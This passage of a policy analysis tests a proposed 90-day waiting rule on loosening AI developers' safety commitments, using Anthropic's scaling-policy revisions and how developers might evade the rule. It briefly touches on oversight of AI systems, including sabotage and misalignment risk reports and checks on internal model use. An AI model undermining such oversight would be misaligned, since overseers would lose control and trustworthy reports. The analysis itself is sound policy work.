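Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights against insiders on 14 May 2025 and launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. Under the draft rule, the old standard would have applied until 12 August, 82 days after the planned launch.

If the company's security already met the old standard, the waiting rule would not have affected the launch. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would have certified on 14 May that no model needed the change. This would have put on record an answer to Greenblatt's most serious suspicion, that Anthropic might have been in breach before the edit.

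If its security fell short, Anthropic would have had to name Opus 4 and either fix the gap or postpone the launch. If the fix had taken 30 days, Anthropic could have launched the model on 13 June. It would have gained nothing from the looser text, which it couldn't have used for another two months. The draft would also have affected more than the launch, because the old policy required the stronger security once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. Anthropic might have had to restrict its own staff's use of the model.

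In either case the company could still have argued that insider theft adds little to the weapons risk. Critics would have had almost three months to respond while the old standard still applied, whereas Greenblatt's objection came a day after the launch.

### The February 2026 rewrite under the draft

Under the waiting rule, the rewrite of 24 February 2026 would have taken effect on 25 May at the earliest. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on the day of the rewrite and gave it to outside partners on 7 April, so the old promise to pause would still have applied to both.

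If the model had crossed only the entry-level researcher threshold, the old policy would have required a written case about the risks of it pursuing its own goals, but no pause. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. S for such a case was therefore probably a matter of weeks. If Mythos Preview had crossed that threshold, the draft would have required the company to write the case, which version 3.0 no longer required.

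If the model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop using it until the model met the old requirements or the wait ended. Its leaders would also have had to name the model on 24 February, 42 days before the public learned how strong it was. If the model met the old requirements, the leaders could have kept it secret for as long as they did.

The requirement to list every change might have had the largest effect. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 and found that Anthropic's announcement didn't specifically identify 58 of them. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Under the draft, none of the 58 would have taken effect until Anthropic listed them. Listing them would not have been hard, since the company has published marked-up comparisons for most of its other revisions.

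The same clause would deal with silent edits. Zhu found nine cases in which developers replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, two of which involved material changes. Under the draft, a developer gains nothing by hiding an edit, because the wait starts only when the developer announces the change.

Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research show how restarting the wait would work. The company replaced the threshold on 24 February and reworded it on 2 April, when the first change would still have been pending. The rewording would have restarted the wait, which would then have ended on 1 July. The company reworded the threshold again on 8 July, and that version would have taken effect on 6 October.

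In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators showed AI progress accelerating by a factor of less than two. METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, according to Zinner. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Under the draft, the April wording would have applied on that date, without the July addition that steady or slowing progress doesn't count. Because the factor was so close to two, the choice of wording might have decided whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

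It would also have affected more than one commitment. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.4 defines as those that cross the threshold for automated research. The company therefore narrowed both promises when it narrowed the threshold. A change to a shared definition should start a wait for every commitment that uses it.

### Loosening early

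The simplest way to get around the rule is to anticipate a launch and loosen the commitment more than 90 days beforehand. Suppose a model will be ready in 120 days but a required safeguard will take 180. If the developer announces a looser commitment today, the 90-day wait will end before the model is ready, so the developer can launch on day 120. This saves 60 days, the same as with no waiting rule.

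A fixed wait delays only developers that discover a problem late. For all eight revisions compared with launch dates earlier in this report, the next launch came within 57 days, so a 90-day wait would still have been running at launch. But developers would adapt by announcing changes earlier, much as executives now adopt their trading plans earlier and sell soon after day 90. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until January 2027. If it announced looser commitments in early December 2026, the wait would end in early March, quite possibly before the model was ready for release.

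The draft makes early loosening more visible. The leaders must name any model in training that they know needs the looser text, and outsiders then have at least 90 days to object. But they can't name a model that doesn't exist yet, even if its abilities are easy to predict.

Lawmakers could close some of this gap by permanently holding every model already in training to the old text. Developers could then no longer use inside knowledge about those models to loosen the commitments that cover them. But where a safeguard takes 700 days to build, this would effectively scrap the model, and developers would be tempted to stop a training run, change a few settings and call the result a new model. The simpler rule seems better, although it still allows early loosening.

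### Postponing the launch or the tests

A developer can comply with the rule by postponing a launch until the wait ends, but it normally loses revenue by doing so. If it has already paused releases for another reason, the wait adds no further loss. Anthropic has paused general releases so that its safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to Eadicicco. It could complete a wait during that pause.

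Under the draft, a developer that postponed a launch would still have to publish its assessment of the affected models 30 days before the change took effect. It might try postponing its tests instead, so that its leaders could honestly certify that they knew of no model needing the looser text. That would fail for any model already in training, which would stay under the old text until 30 days after the developer published its results. The draft would therefore mostly prevent this evasion, provided that someone can check when training started.

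### Keeping the model inside the company

The old text covers internal use, so a developer can't escape the rule by not releasing a model. But outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic's promise to report on riskier internal models within 30 days applies only once the company itself decides that a model is riskier. In version 3.0, the promise covered risks from all of the company's capability thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons, but by version 3.4 it covered only automated research and misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals of their own.

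The draft covers internal use, but a developer could break it there undetected. Someone with access to training and usage records would have to check for violations. Embedded evaluators, one of the five elements Amodei proposes for AI legislation, could do this.

### Reinterpreting the text

Anthropic's policy gives the officer responsible for it the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a developer has published its interpretation of a threshold, changing that interpretation triggers a waiting period under the draft rule, but the first interpretation does not.

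A waiting rule could make this problem worse. GovAI explains that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because costly safeguards gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic can no longer escape a requirement quickly by editing it, the company will be more tempted to interpret the requirement leniently.

Developers don't always give in to the temptation to choose a convenient reading of a threshold. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic declared its research threshold met. But Zinner points out that readers cannot assess the forecasts behind that decision, because the company redacted some of them. An outside evaluator should therefore review the first application of each threshold. Requiring developers to publish worked examples in advance would also leave them less room to choose a convenient reading.

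### Being vague from the start

A developer that never makes a specific promise has nothing to loosen, but the draft would delay a move from specific to vague wording. Zhu found such a move in Google DeepMind's framework. The company's threshold for AI research had mentioned doubling the pace of progress compared with 2020–2024. The next version referred only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, while the announcement described the company's ability levels as "sharpened". Under the draft, the old wording would have remained in force for at least 90 days.

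But a new developer could start with the vague version, and an existing one could adopt it after a single wait. Preventing this evasion would require a rule about what frameworks must contain.

### Delayed corrections

The argument's fifth premise is that the drawbacks of waiting are acceptable. Karnofsky's main objection to how people judge policy changes bears directly on this premise. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he argues that a bad reason shouldn't be enough to change a good policy, but that policies in general shouldn't be hard to revise. He wants people to judge each change on its merits. A fixed wait ignores the merits by design, so it delays a good change as long as a bad one.

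Anthropic's July 2026 revision gives some idea of how much the rule would delay. The company listed five main changes. One, a promise to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, was stricter and would have applied immediately. Another let several reviewers divide an unredacted report between them, which might or might not count as a change under the rule. The other three would have waited until October: the reworded research threshold, the narrower staff access to unredacted reports, and permission for a report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier.

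For the August risk report, Anthropic would therefore have had to include recent developments at short notice and share highly sensitive information with more of its staff. Both are real burdens, and sharing the information could create a security risk, which is the sort of case the outside waiver is for. But neither would have stopped the company from releasing a model.

The securities studies suggest that a waiting period can be tolerable even if it delays honest sales along with suspicious ones, as the SEC's rule does. The companies that stopped using trading plans were mainly those whose earlier sales looked opportunistic. This evidence applies only partly to AI safety commitments, because delaying a stock sale meant to fund a house purchase hurts one executive, while keeping a safety policy that wastes testers' time can affect everyone who relies on their work.

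The draft also lets developers admit at any time that a promise was a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly dropping a commitment is better than silently breaking it later, and especially better than silently changing the policy just before a release.

### Waiting while rivals go ahead

A developer held to an old commitment could lose ground to rivals with weaker ones. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause, and GovAI largely accepts that the problem is real. Anthropic launched three models within 61 days in early 2026, so a 90-day delay could set a developer back by more than one round of competition.

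However, the wait also limits how far a developer can fall behind. If a safeguard would take 700 days, a developer that kept its promise would fall 700 days behind, but under the draft rule it could change the promise and lose only 90. A waiting rule is therefore easier on a developer under pressure than an unbreakable commitment, though it is more burdensome than today's freedom to change policies overnight. That burden falls most heavily on the developers that promised the most.

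The trading studies help little here, because executives seldom lose anything when a competitor's executive sells first. The Peizer case is more relevant, because he avoided one broker's waiting period by switching brokers. To prevent the equivalent in AI, a waiting rule would have to cover all the leading developers in a market. A state law could cover companies that operate in that state, but it wouldn't restrain a developer abroad.

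To deal with reckless rivals, METR suggested instead that a developer could keep its commitment but include an exception that it would have to invoke openly. The developer would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was continuing only because others were, and that its own work was no longer safe. Few companies would make such a damaging admission lightly, so the exception might be safer than OpenAI's clause about rivals. But GovAI warns that a company that wanted to use such an exception would have an incentive to argue that it was adding very little to the risk. Requiring the authorities to agree first would reduce that problem, but they may not be equipped to decide quickly.

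### Promising less

The most serious drawback is that developers might make fewer or weaker commitments. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought about later changes the way its critics do. He led a major rewrite, so his statement is better evidence than a lobbyist's prediction, but it is still one person's account of what he would have done.

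A waiting rule might discourage a developer from making safety promises. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a promise will turn out to be unworkable and delay a launch by the full 90 days. If each day of delay costs $10 million, the rule adds an expected cost of $180 million to making the promise. The developer will leave the promise out unless it expects at least that much benefit, perhaps in customers' trust or its ability to recruit.

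Companies and law firms similarly predicted that a waiting period would discourage executives from using trading plans, but the use of plans fell only slightly. This is weak evidence that developers would keep making ambitious promises under a waiting rule, because executives get a legal defence in return for waiting and developers get no comparable protection for making a voluntary promise.

Lawmakers could reduce the danger by specifying some commitments themselves, so that no developer could avoid the wait by leaving them out. The minimum might include numerical thresholds where tests allow them, a named safeguard for each threshold and coverage of internal models. METR said in 2023 that it didn't intend voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. If lawmakers imposed only the wait, developers' frameworks could require so little that they rarely changed.
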